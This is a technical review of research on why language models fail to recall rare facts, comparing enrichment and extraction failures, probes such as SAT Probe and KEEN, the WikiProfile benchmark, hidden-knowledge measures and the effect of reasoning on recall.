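| Measure | Enrichment failures | Extraction failures |
|---|---|---|
| Association between subject and right object | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| Association between subject and wrong answer | 0.81 | 1.69 |
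| Robustness of the wrong answer | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Uncertainty of the prediction | 4.54 | 4.76 |

Robustness is the share of noise samples that failed to make the model prefer the right object. Extraction failures were much easier to correct with noise, as we'd expect if the right object already scored almost as high as the wrong one.

Uncertainty is the entropy of the model's prediction, which is higher when the probability is spread over more words. The paper states that models are less certain in enrichment failures, but its table shows slightly higher entropy for extraction failures. Either the text or the table must be wrong, so uncertainty can't help distinguish the groups here.

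The association figures are the paper's main evidence that enrichment failures concern relatively unknown subjects. Each figure is the inner product of the subject's and object's input vectors before the first layer, not a document count. An inner product depends on the length of the vectors as well as their direction. An obscure name also usually consists of several pieces that occur in other names, so the vector for "Men" in "Pietro Mennea" contains little about Mennea. A low figure may therefore mean that few documents mention the two entities together, or only that the subject has an unusual name.

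The wrong answer is also more strongly associated with the subject than the right one in both groups, so misleading associations aren't unique to extraction failures. The relative gap is larger for enrichment failures, where the wrong answer's figure is 1.7 times the right answer's, compared with 1.4 times for extraction failures.

A direct test was feasible for GPT-J because Kandpal and colleagues had already located the entities in its training corpus. Researchers could count the documents that mention both the subject and object of each ParaRel fact, then check whether enrichment fails more often as the count falls.

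### The same corpus with different failures

Comparing Pythia and GPT-J is a rough substitute for that test. Both were trained on the Pile, so a given fact should have about the same count for each, although one version of Pythia was trained on a deduplicated Pile. Their accuracy is also similar. If the count alone determined which step fails, they should have similar shares of enrichment failures, but the shares are 30% for Pythia and 67% for GPT-J.

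Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has less general world knowledge than more recent models. That fits the comparison with Llama-2 but not the one with Pythia, which is slightly less accurate than GPT-J on its prompts.

The different sets of prompts probably aren't the main reason. GPT-J has about 16,000 enrichment failures in its smaller set and Pythia has about 9,400 in its larger one, so the sets would have to differ a great deal to produce this result.

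The test might also miss some of GPT-J's subject enrichment. Meng and colleagues found that GPT-J's early attention is more active than GPT-2 XL's. If that attention adds some of the attributes at the subject's last token, an object could be prominent in the hidden state without ranking high in any MLP's output. It is unknown whether Pythia also enriches subjects this way.

The logit lens itself may work differently on the two models. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) compared three ways of reading the right answer from hidden states. They tested eight newer models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families on 500 PopQA questions each. An answer counted as readable if its first token scored higher than up to eight other answers to the same kind of question, such as other cities for a question about a birthplace. This test is stricter than reaching the top 1%,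 because a word can't pass just by being the right type.

| Method of reading | Share of failures with a readable right answer |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23% to 42% |
| Tuned lens, which corrects the logit lens layer by layer | 33% to 43% |
| Probe trained to pick out right answers | 27% to 31% |
| Same probe trained on random labels | 10% to 15% |

The models differ by up to 19 percentage points when measured with the logit lens but by less than 4 with the trained probe, so much of the apparent difference between them may come from the lens. The methods also give different results on individual questions, and all three recovered the right answer in only 10% to 16% of failures.

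An earlier version of the same paper reported that recall fails in different ways in different model families. Ruscio and Thompson later found that they had normalised the final state twice, because common software returns it already normalised. The difference between families disappeared when they corrected the error.

None of this settles the case of GPT-J. Ruscio and Thompson didn't test GPT-J or Pythia, and they read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, whereas Yu and colleagues read MLP outputs at the subject. The logit lens also works at least partly in GPT-J, since it finds the right object for most correct answers in all three models. But correct answers probably have the strongest signals, and a less sensitive method would miss the weaker signals first.

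The comparison shows that a fact's count doesn't determine how this method classifies an error. It may also mean that one model fails to enrich a rare subject while another enriches it but picks the wrong attribute. To find out, researchers would have to apply a trained probe to both models on the same prompts.

### Popularity and reliance on the subject

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on obscure subjects, because it classifies errors by how much the model relied on the subject. The researchers tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 12,293 facts from Wikidata. For each answer, they blocked attention to the subject and measured how far the model's predictions shifted. They called a wrong answer associated if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

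For example, a model that gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace is probably drawing on a strong link between him and the city, whereas a model that gives Portland as Brenda Johnston's may be using little more than the fact that the answer should be a city.

Only 16% of Llama-3's errors and 14% of Mistral's were associated. In Llama-3, the proportion depended heavily on the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views:

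| Popularity of the subject | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of three groups | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest of three groups | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors thus make up about 1% of wrong answers about the least popular subjects and 29% of those about the most popular. When Llama-3 gets a fact about an obscure subject wrong, the subject nearly always contributes little to its answer.

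The subject's own state is also weaker in unassociated errors. In layers 10 to 15, its vector was about 5% shorter than for correct answers, while for associated errors it was about the same length. Disturbing the subject's state directly, without changing attention, also had a much smaller effect on unassociated errors. This suggests that the subject's state contains little useful information, and not just that attention fails to collect it.

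The two classifications only partly overlap. In the Obama example, the error is associated because the model uses his name to arrive at Chicago. In the scheme of Yu and colleagues, the same error is an extraction failure if Honolulu was also prominent at his name, and an enrichment failure otherwise. This difference may explain why extraction failures are so common in Llama-2 and associated errors so rare in Llama-3, though the models and questions also differ.

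Cheang and colleagues also use the average for correct answers as their threshold, which is demanding because many correct answers must fall below it. "Unassociated" therefore includes errors where the subject contributed moderately as well as those where it contributed hardly at all. As in causal tracing, differences in confidence could exaggerate the contrast between popular and obscure subjects.

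If a model has stored a fact, the fact's popularity may matter less to how recall fails. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) sorted about 150 errors on such facts into incorrect, uncertain and irrelevant replies. Incorrect replies accounted for 28 of 51 errors in the least popular group and 27 of 52 in the most popular. In most of the failures, the right answer never became prominent in the later layers. The sample is small, and the categories describe what the model wrote rather than which step failed.

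### Weak attention as a sign of error

Llama-2 models tend to attend less to the subject when they answer incorrectly. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared models of different sizes. For many of the basketball players whose birth year only the larger model got right, the larger model also attended relatively more to the player's name than the smaller one did.

They built a predictor of errors on this finding, called SAT Probe. It takes the attention weight from the last token of the prompt to the subject in every head of every layer, which gives 1,024 numbers $A$ in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. If the subject has several tokens, it uses the highest weight among them. A simple weighted sum then estimates the probability that the answer is correct:

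$$\hat{P}(\text{correct}) = \sigma(w^{\top}A + b)$$

The researchers fitted $w$ and $b$ separately for each relation, on questions with known answers. They compared the probe with two simpler predictors, the subject's popularity (measured by Wikidata site links) and the model's confidence (the probability it assigned to its answer). Each score below is the chance that the predictor ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

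| Question | Llama-2 model | Popularity | Attention | Confidence | Attention and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball player's birth year | 7B | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| | 70B | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Football team's founding year | 7B | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| | 70B | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Film's director | 7B | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| | 70B | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
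| Song's performer | 7B | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| | 70B | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Attention predicted errors better than popularity in every row, but only barely for football teams in the largest model. Confidence did better still. Attention did much better than confidence on some other questions for which the researchers had no popularity figures, such as a person's mother tongue (0.98 against 0.89 in the 7B model) and citizenship (0.71 against 0.51).

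The comparison somewhat favours attention over popularity. Popularity is a single number that needs no access to the model, while the probe learns which of a thousand weights matter for each relation. A single probe trained on all relations together scored 0.71 on football teams in the 70B model, below popularity's 0.76. The researchers also excluded basketball players with fewer than five site links, because many of those entries were not professional players. Popularity might have predicted errors better if the data had included more of the long tail.

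Attention weights can't show which step failed, either. The last token may attend weakly to a name because an attention head failed, or because enrichment failed earlier in the network and left no useful information in the name's state.

### Reading the subject before asking the question

Another probe, KEEN, avoids that ambiguity by using only the subject. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, put each subject in the neutral sentence "This document describes …" and took its hidden state from about three-quarters of the way through the network. They trained KEEN to predict from this state the share of questions about the subject that the model would answer correctly. They used 3,472 subjects from PopQA, with an average of 5.3 questions each.

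| Model | Correlation of KEEN with accuracy | Correlation of page views with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.58 | 0.25 |

At this point the model hasn't seen a question, so no attention head can have picked the wrong attribute. Yet the subject's state already contains a good deal of information about how well the model will do, as we'd expect if many errors begin with poor enrichment. KEEN scores for certain subjects also went up after Llama-2 was trained further on Wikipedia articles about them.

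But KEEN predicts an average for each subject, so it can't explain why a model knows where someone was born but not whom they married. The page views in the table are also raw totals, which a few very famous subjects dominate. Gottesman and Geva tried the logarithm of page views as well. KEEN still did better in every case, but in a related test on generated biographies, using the logarithm raised the correlation for popularity in one model from 0.37 to 0.65, almost level with KEEN's 0.66.

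Cheang and colleagues split the comparison by type of error, which changes the picture considerably. These are their scores for Llama-3-8B, on the same scale as those for SAT Probe:

| Predictor | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Subject popularity | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the subject | 0.91 | 0.65 |
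| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |

Popularity predicts unassociated errors nearly as well as the internal signals do, and it is easy to look up. For associated errors, popularity and probability are useless and the internal signals are weak. The attention result follows partly from the definitions, because the researchers used attention to separate the two groups, but the hidden states show the same contrast.

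This also explains how errors can have weaker attention on average even if some have strong attention. In Llama-3, 84% of errors were unassociated, so any average over all wrong answers mostly reflects them.

These studies all compare internal signals with popularity, not with counts from the training corpus. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), the correlation between an entity's page views and the probability a model gives its name averaged 0.70 across 22 models and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. An internal signal may therefore outperform popularity partly because it reflects training frequency more closely. Comparing KEEN with training-document counts for Pythia would show how much of KEEN's advantage remains.

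### Repairing the step that failed

If the classification is right, a repair aimed at the MLPs should help with enrichment failures and one aimed at attention should help with extraction failures. Yu and colleagues developed a form of fine-tuning that targets both. For a question with correct answer $y$ and wrong answer $y'$, it minimises

$$-\sum_{\ell}\log p_m^{\ell}(y)\;-\;\sum_{\ell}\log\frac{p_a^{\ell}(y)}{p_a^{\ell}(y')}$$

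in addition to the usual fine-tuning loss. Here $p_m^{\ell}$ and $p_a^{\ell}$ are the probabilities that the logit lens gives for layer $\ell$'s MLP and attention outputs. The first term makes the right answer more prominent in the MLPs, and the second makes attention favour it over the wrong one.

They trained each model on questions it had got wrong, then tested it on paraphrases of the same questions. They also checked how many of its originally correct answers it kept. On Natural Questions, the results were:

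| Model | Fixed by ordinary fine-tuning | Fixed by targeted fine-tuning | Kept after ordinary fine-tuning | Kept after targeted fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 41.8% | 47.6% | 82.3% | 95.5% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 37.9% | 46.9% | 89.9% | 92.4% |
| GPT-J | 34.4% | 43.8% | 86.0% | 89.4% |

The targeted version also fixed more errors than ordinary fine-tuning on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions (48.2% against 44.1% in Llama-2, 45.9% against 34.7% in Pythia, and 49.7% against 46.0% in GPT-J). The improvement is useful, but the models still answered more than half of the paraphrased questions incorrectly.

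The experiment provides very little evidence about the two failure types. The researchers always used both terms of the loss together and didn't report results separately for enrichment and extraction failures. They applied both terms to layers 20 to 25, although they had used an intervention to trace enrichment failures to MLPs in the lower layers. Because training supplies the right answers, a successful repair doesn't show whether the model had stored the fact beforehand.

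One piece of indirect evidence comes from DoLa, a method that contrasts a model's later layers with its earlier ones. It fixed only 17% to 27% of errors on Natural Questions but 38% to 47% on TruthfulQA. Yu and colleagues suggest that errors on Natural Questions often come from missing knowledge, which DoLa can't supply. But the models had to write out their answers on Natural Questions and only had to rank given options on TruthfulQA, so the format may account for much of the difference.

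A proper test would apply each term separately to each type of failure. If strengthening the MLPs fixed both types equally well, the classification would have little practical use.

Even then, a successful repair might not locate the fault. Ruscio and Thompson changed only the model's final state $h$, just before the output layer:

$$h' = h + (T - \langle h, u\rangle)\,u$$

The unit vector $u$ points towards the right answer's first token, and $T$ is the median support that correct answers have in this direction. The edit made the model choose the right first token in 83% to 92% of failures, compared with less than 1% for random changes of the same size. It worked somewhat more often on failures where the logit lens had found no readable trace of the right answer earlier in the network than on similar failures where it had found one.

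A change at the very end, like an edit to a single layer, can override a fault elsewhere. It also fixes less than it seems to, since the whole answer was correct in only 30% to 38% of these failures once the model finished it.

Their most informative repair uses pairs of prompts that ask the same question in different formats, where the model answers one correctly and the other incorrectly. Copying the last token's hidden state from the successful run into the failed run, about three-quarters of the way through the network, corrected the first token of the answer in 56% to 89% of the failed runs. Copying a state from a different question did so in at most 12%, so the copied state evidently contains something specific to the fact.

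They then copied only part of the later computation. Copying late MLP outputs corrected 50% to 90% of the failures. Copying late attention outputs corrected 24% to 64%, and in most models this wasn't reliably better than copying attention outputs from an unrelated question. Yu and colleagues attribute extraction failures to attention in the upper layers, but these results suggest that late MLPs at the end of the prompt can also be involved. The experiment used only 18 to 45 pairs per model, so it doesn't establish that the MLPs matter more. It also covers only facts that the model gets right in at least one format.

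## Are rare facts missing from the model, or stored but hard to retrieve?

The strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested can reproduce nearly all rare Wikipedia facts when given the text that precedes them, but often can't answer plain questions about them. Small models frequently fail at both. Many rare facts therefore seem to be stored but hard to retrieve, at least in large models and for facts that Wikipedia covers. The evidence is weaker for the claim that retrieval has replaced storage as the main difficulty with rare facts, because continuing the original text is a much easier test than answering a question.

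### Testing storage and recall separately

WikiProfile, Calderon and colleagues' benchmark, contains 2,150 facts with ten questions about each. It requires no access to a model's weights or training data. The facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, which models have very probably seen in training.

One fact is that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Two tasks test whether a model has encoded this. In the first, the model receives the Wikipedia text up to "along with bassist" and continues it. In the second, it receives the same text followed by a question about the bassist's name, because a chat model might continue the sentence without naming anyone.

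Four questions then test whether the model can supply the fact without the paragraph. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, one in wording close to Wikipedia's and the other in conversational English. Two reverse questions ask which band Paterson formed with the three musicians from Friends Again. The other four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

Each model answered every question eight times, and another language model graded the answers. If $c_q$ answers to question $q$ are correct and $i_q$ are incorrect, the question's grade is

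$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

Vague or partly correct answers don't count. With six correct answers, one incorrect and one vague, the grade is 6/7, or about 0.86. A model encodes a fact $f$ if it passes at least one of the encoding tasks $E_f$, and knows it if it passes all of the knowledge questions $Q_f$:

$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q \in E_f,\; g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall\, q \in Q_f,\; g(q) > 0.5$$

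Suppose a model completes the paragraph with "Bobby Paterson" seven times out of eight and passes both direct questions, but names the band in only two of eight answers to a reverse question. The fact then counts as encoded but not known.

The researchers measured knowledge with and without thinking, the text that a model generates for itself before it answers. They always measured encoding without it, so that a model couldn't work out the answer step by step from other facts. The combinations give five profiles, with these shares of facts in four of the 13 models:

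| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
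| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini-3 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts in WikiProfile. GPT-5.2 encoded slightly fewer (92%), but over 70% of the facts it didn't know were still ones it had encoded and failed to recall. The frequency curves are usually taken to show that a network lacks the capacity to store rare facts, but that can't explain most of these models' errors on WikiProfile.

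Encoding failures fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to 23% in the 27-billion version, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that a larger model stores more but doesn't necessarily get better at accessing it, though their figures suggest that access improves too. The 1-billion model directly recalled about 6% of the facts it had encoded, compared with 24% for the 4-billion, 37% for the 12-billion and 47% for the 27-billion version. Recall failures still became more common because the larger models had encoded many more facts that they could fail to recall.

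### Popular and rare pages

To see how rarity affects each step, the researchers compared facts from the 20% of pages with the fewest views and the 20% with the most. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Multiplying these rates gives the outcome for every 100 facts:

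| Outcome without thinking | Popular pages | Rare pages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not encoded | 0.5 | 5.5 | +5.0 |
| Encoded but not recalled | 15.3 | 34.7 | +19.4 |
| Encoded and recalled | 84.2 | 59.8 | −24.4 |

The model fails on about 24 more facts per hundred when the pages are rare, and in about 19 of those cases it has encoded the fact but fails to recall it. Improving recall could therefore reduce errors more than encoding additional facts.

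In relative terms, however, encoding is more sensitive to popularity than recall is. For less popular facts, the encoding failure rate rises elevenfold, from 0.5% to 5.5%, while the recall failure rate among encoded facts rises about 2.4-fold, from 15.4% to 36.7%. The paper reports these percentages but doesn't calculate the ratios. Encoding still contributes fewer of the extra errors because it so rarely fails for popular facts.

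The elevenfold figure is imprecise because 0.5% of the roughly 430 facts in each group is only about two facts. But the model would have to miss about ten popular facts instead of two for the two ratios to be equal, so the direction of the result is probably right.

The recall gap was also larger than the encoding gap in percentage points in nine of the other 12 models. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, so the capacity explanation may still hold for many rare facts in small models.

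### One pass in two, or four passes in four

Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model succeeds on at least one of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. They set different thresholds because, they argue, one success in any context is enough to show that a fact is stored, whereas robust knowledge shouldn't depend on how someone asks. These thresholds suit their definitions but make the rates of encoding and knowing harder to compare.

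A model with an independent 80% chance of passing each of the six tasks would encode 96% of facts ($1 - 0.2^2$) but know only 41% ($0.8^4$). Most of its errors would be classified as recall failures, even though the knowledge questions were no harder than the encoding tasks.

The rules also affect the comparison between rare and popular facts. If results on the tasks were independent, Gemini-3-Pro's encoding rates would mean that it passes each encoding task 93% of the time for popular facts and 77% for rare ones. Its recall rates would mean that it passes each knowledge question 96% of the time for popular facts and 89% for rare ones. The gap between popular and rare facts would then be larger for the encoding tasks (16 percentage points) than for the knowledge questions (7 points), the reverse of the published comparison.

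Real results aren't independent, because a model that can answer one question about Paterson can probably answer another. This calculation is therefore an extreme case, but GPT-5's results suggest that it is still relevant. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. If the two directions were independent, it would pass all four for about 61% of those facts. It actually did so for about 65%.

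The direct questions are the fairest comparison with the encoding tasks because both have the same answer. Based on the direct questions alone, the share of encoded facts that GPT-5 failed to recall would fall from about 35% to 17%. Recall would still be a larger problem than encoding, but by a much smaller margin.

The second phrasing may also lower the known rate, because a fact counts as known only if the model succeeds with both phrasings. The researchers found no significant difference in performance between phrasings in 104 statistical tests, but average accuracy can be the same even if the model fails on different facts under each phrasing.

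The main result held when the pass threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.99. Encoding in the strongest models stayed close to saturation, so their success on the encoding tasks doesn't depend on narrow majorities. The higher threshold doesn't resolve the difference between one pass and four.

### What the context gives away

The paragraph could also make the encoding tasks too easy by helping the model guess the answer. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a language model select answers that don't appear in the preceding text and shouldn't be obvious from it. For instance, the Love and Money paragraph names the singer, drummer and keyboardist but not the bassist.

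The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, provides a rough check on whether the paragraphs reveal the answers. It was given the same paragraphs and encoded only 14% of the facts, so most paragraphs evidently don't contain enough for a small model to work out the answer. A larger model might infer more from the same context. If it associates James Grant and Stuart Kerr with Bobby Paterson, it could name the bassist without having linked him to the band. It might also have memorised the sentence as a string of words. Testing a large model on paragraphs about events after its training ended would show how often it can guess the answer from this kind of context.

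A much smaller hint also corrects many errors. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (a separate study from Ruscio and Thompson's paper with the same main title), Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. Across 16 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, this cue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on three sets of English questions. These figures exclude single-token answers, where the cue would be the whole answer.

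The cue works partly by supplying information. It helped more when the token had more characters, and knowing that a name starts with "Bob" rules out most bassists. Sok and colleagues therefore call these errors "cue-recoverable" and treat whether the model had encoded the fact as a separate question. They have two pieces of evidence that it often had. First, the models could also answer most of these questions by reasoning, without the cue. Second, when the correct first token wasn't among a model's leading candidates, the model continued more confidently from it than from a wrong first token that it had assigned the same probability and that began the same type of answer.

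That comparison controls for some of the information a hint reveals, which the WikiProfile paragraphs don't. But the study doesn't separate rare facts from common ones. The cue fixed about two-thirds of errors when the correct first token had ranked second to fifth in the model's predictions, but under a third when it had ranked below the top thousand. If rare answers usually rank lower, the cue should help less with them.

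### How rare the rare facts are

WikiProfile doesn't cover the rarest facts. Every fact in it appears in the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia page, and Calderon and colleagues deliberately chose facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that small models would have something to recall. They caution that the results may not carry over to other text. A fact like Adam Kalai's birthday, which the corpus may give once or not at all, is unlikely to be in the benchmark. Li found that even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters has trouble identifying little-cited computer scientists, which suggests that encoding is still far from complete for more obscure subjects.

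Page views are also only a proxy for training frequency, and they are counted per page rather than per fact. Calderon and colleagues expect a more direct measure to show even stronger trends, which is plausible because misclassified facts make the rare and popular groups look more alike. But a more direct measure could widen the encoding gap as well as the recall gap, so it wouldn't necessarily strengthen the case that recall is the main problem.

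Better counts are possible for models with open training data. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) built a searchable index of Dolma, the 11-terabyte corpus used to train the OLMo models. The index let them count 100 entities in about 20 minutes, instead of the 20 hours an ordinary text search would take. About two-thirds of the English named entities they took from Wikidata appeared fewer than 1,000 times, and about 5% appeared more than 100,000 times.

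These counts cover single names, so they don't show how many documents connect two entities, and they group together people with the same name. But combined with the WikiProfile tests, a corpus index like this could show whether encoding and recall fail at different counts.

### Asking the question backwards

Models often find a fact harder to recall when the question reverses the order in which the text gave it (the reversal curse). Twelve of the 13 models in WikiProfile recalled fewer facts from reverse questions than from direct ones. The larger models failed only the reverse questions for 40% to 50% of the facts they didn't know without thinking.

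The disadvantage mostly disappeared in the multiple-choice versions. Nine models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models store the association in both directions and have trouble only producing the reverse answer.

A simpler explanation is that the model works forward from the answer options. The multiple-choice question about Paterson's band includes "Love and Money" as an option, so the model can recall that band's bassist, as it would for a direct question, and check whether he matches the man in the question. It could recognise the reverse answer this way even if it has stored the link only from the band to the bassist. The result shows that the model has stored something useful for the reverse question, but not that the association works in both directions.

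The frequency of the two entities also matters. He and colleagues studied relations that hold in both directions, such as being married or siblings. They asked OLMo 2 models whether each statement was true and counted a fact as recognised if the model accepted the statement with any of up to 36 combinations of the entities' names. The 13-billion-parameter model accepted that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego.

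In general, the models recognised a fact more often when the frequent entity came first, regardless of the order in which Wikidata had recorded it. When both entities appeared more than 100,000 times, their order made no significant difference. Some reversal failures may therefore be long-tail failures, because the question starts from an entity the model has learned little about.

This asymmetry appeared in a recognition test, a format in which Calderon and colleagues found no disadvantage for reverse questions. Both results can hold because the studies define direction differently. In WikiProfile, direction depends on which entity comes first in the Wikipedia text, and either entity may be the more frequent one. A yes-or-no question also gives the model no alternatives to compare.

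### Right answers that the model never gives

Researchers with access to a model's hidden states can look for stored facts without supplying the original paragraph. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a question as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

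The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe. The probe is a simple classifier that reads the hidden state after the model has processed a question with a proposed answer. If the probe ranks answers better than any score from the outputs, the model has hidden knowledge.

For example, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus from Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012. Its output probabilities ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, so $K$ was 0.375. The probe ranked all eight correctly, so $K$ was 1.

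The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On average, the probe's $K$ was 40% higher than the best result from the models' outputs, although the difference was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. Asking a model whether a proposed answer was true gave better scores than using the probability that it would generate that answer, so some of the knowledge missing from a model's answers can be recovered without examining its internals.

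Gekhman and colleagues also sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. When they added the correct answer from the dataset to the candidates, the probe ranked it above every wrong one in about 9% of all questions, even though the model had never generated it. Sampling more answers wouldn't recover such facts in practice.

We can be less sure that these models had stored all of those answers. The probe learned mainly from correct answers that the model had preferred and wrong answers sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. It may have learned partly to tell well-formed names from odd ones, and the added answers were all well-formed names. Adding real but incorrect names that the model had also never generated would test this. Sok and colleagues come close to this control by comparing correct and incorrect first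 tokens matched by type and probability.

Hidden knowledge also isn't specific to rare facts. The models answered only about 21% of the questions correctly with ordinary generation. The researchers attribute this to the obscurity of the facts, but they didn't compare popular and rare subjects. Choosing the probe's top-ranked answer would raise accuracy to 32% when the correct answer is always among the candidates. The models would still get about two-thirds of the questions wrong, so hidden knowledge explains only some of the errors in models of this size.

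### Why thinking helps with a simple fact

In WikiProfile, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that thinking-trained models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and less than 20% of those they hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps models access what they have stored. However, facts that a model hasn't encoded are probably also more obscure, so some of the difference may come from difficulty rather than storage.

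Thinking made the GPT-5 and Gemini models correct more consistently across the eight answers, so it can't have helped them mainly by making the answers more varied and thus one of them more likely to be right. In the three larger Gemma 3 models, which were only instructed to reason step by step, it made correct answers less consistent. The benefit may therefore depend on training a model to think, although the families differ in other ways too.

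Thinking raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones, narrowing the gap from about 21 points to 12.5. But there were more failures to recover among the rare facts, and thinking removed a smaller share of them. It removed 55% of the recall failures on rare facts (20.1 of 36.7 points) and about 73% of those on popular facts (11.3 of 15.4), so in this sense rare facts are also harder to recover. With thinking, recall of encoded facts failed four times as often for rare facts as for popular ones, up from 2.4 times without it.

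In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested what thinking contributes by replacing Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of template questions like those in PopQA. A single copy helped less, so the extra computation matters even when the text has no useful content. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy improved up to about 2,000 tokens of repeated text and then declined.

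The content of the reasoning also helps. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that linked the answer to the question, and gave the rest to the same model with reasoning turned off. The model did better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. The facts recovered most of the improvement from reasoning in pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. The researchers call this factual priming, after the way one memory makes a related one easier for people to retrieve.

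In one example, the model was asked to name the 10th king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it answered Jitari Malla. When given a list of the first nine kings that it had generated earlier, it correctly answered Birendra. The list may have helped the model recall the fact, or it may have changed the question, since naming the king who followed the ninth may be easier than knowing who was tenth.

Priming works less well when the recalled facts are wrong. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was correct, but only 32.2% when at least one was wrong. Harder questions account for part of this difference, because they lead to errors in both the reasoning and the answer. The difference was smaller but still present among attempts at the same question.

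This may be why thinking recovers a smaller share of rare facts. A model can recall many true facts about a famous band before naming its bassist, but for an obscure band it may have few to recall and be more likely to invent some. Gekhman and colleagues didn't test this, but splitting their results by subject popularity would.

### Why a recall failure isn't yet an extraction failure

Recall failures differ from extraction failures, although in both the model appears to contain the answer but not output it. A recall failure is a difference between prompts: the model gives the answer to one but not another. Extraction can fail within a single prompt, when the correct object is prominent at the subject tokens but the model outputs something else.

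A recall failure can begin with poor enrichment. The Wikipedia paragraph identifies Love and Money as a Scottish band from Glasgow before the model has to name the bassist. In a short question, the model may fail to identify the three ordinary words "Love and Money" as that band. Paterson's name then never becomes prominent in the model's representation of the subject, even though, by the behavioural definition, the model has encoded the fact.

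The model might also complete the paragraph without using the band's name, for example by relying on memorised wording or the names of the other musicians. Success in context would then not be evidence that the MLPs can supply Paterson's name at the end of the name "Love and Money".

Reverse questions add another mismatch. When the question is about Paterson's band, Paterson is the subject and the band is the object. A model may enrich "Love and Money" correctly and extract the bassist when asked for him, but still have no path from Paterson to the band. WikiProfile counts this as a recall failure if the model fails the reverse questions even with thinking, although the circuit for the direct question worked.

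The probe in *Inside-Out* doesn't establish an extraction failure either, because that requires the answer to be prominent before anyone has supplied it. The probe reads the hidden state after the model has seen a proposed answer, so it measures whether the model can recognise that answer.

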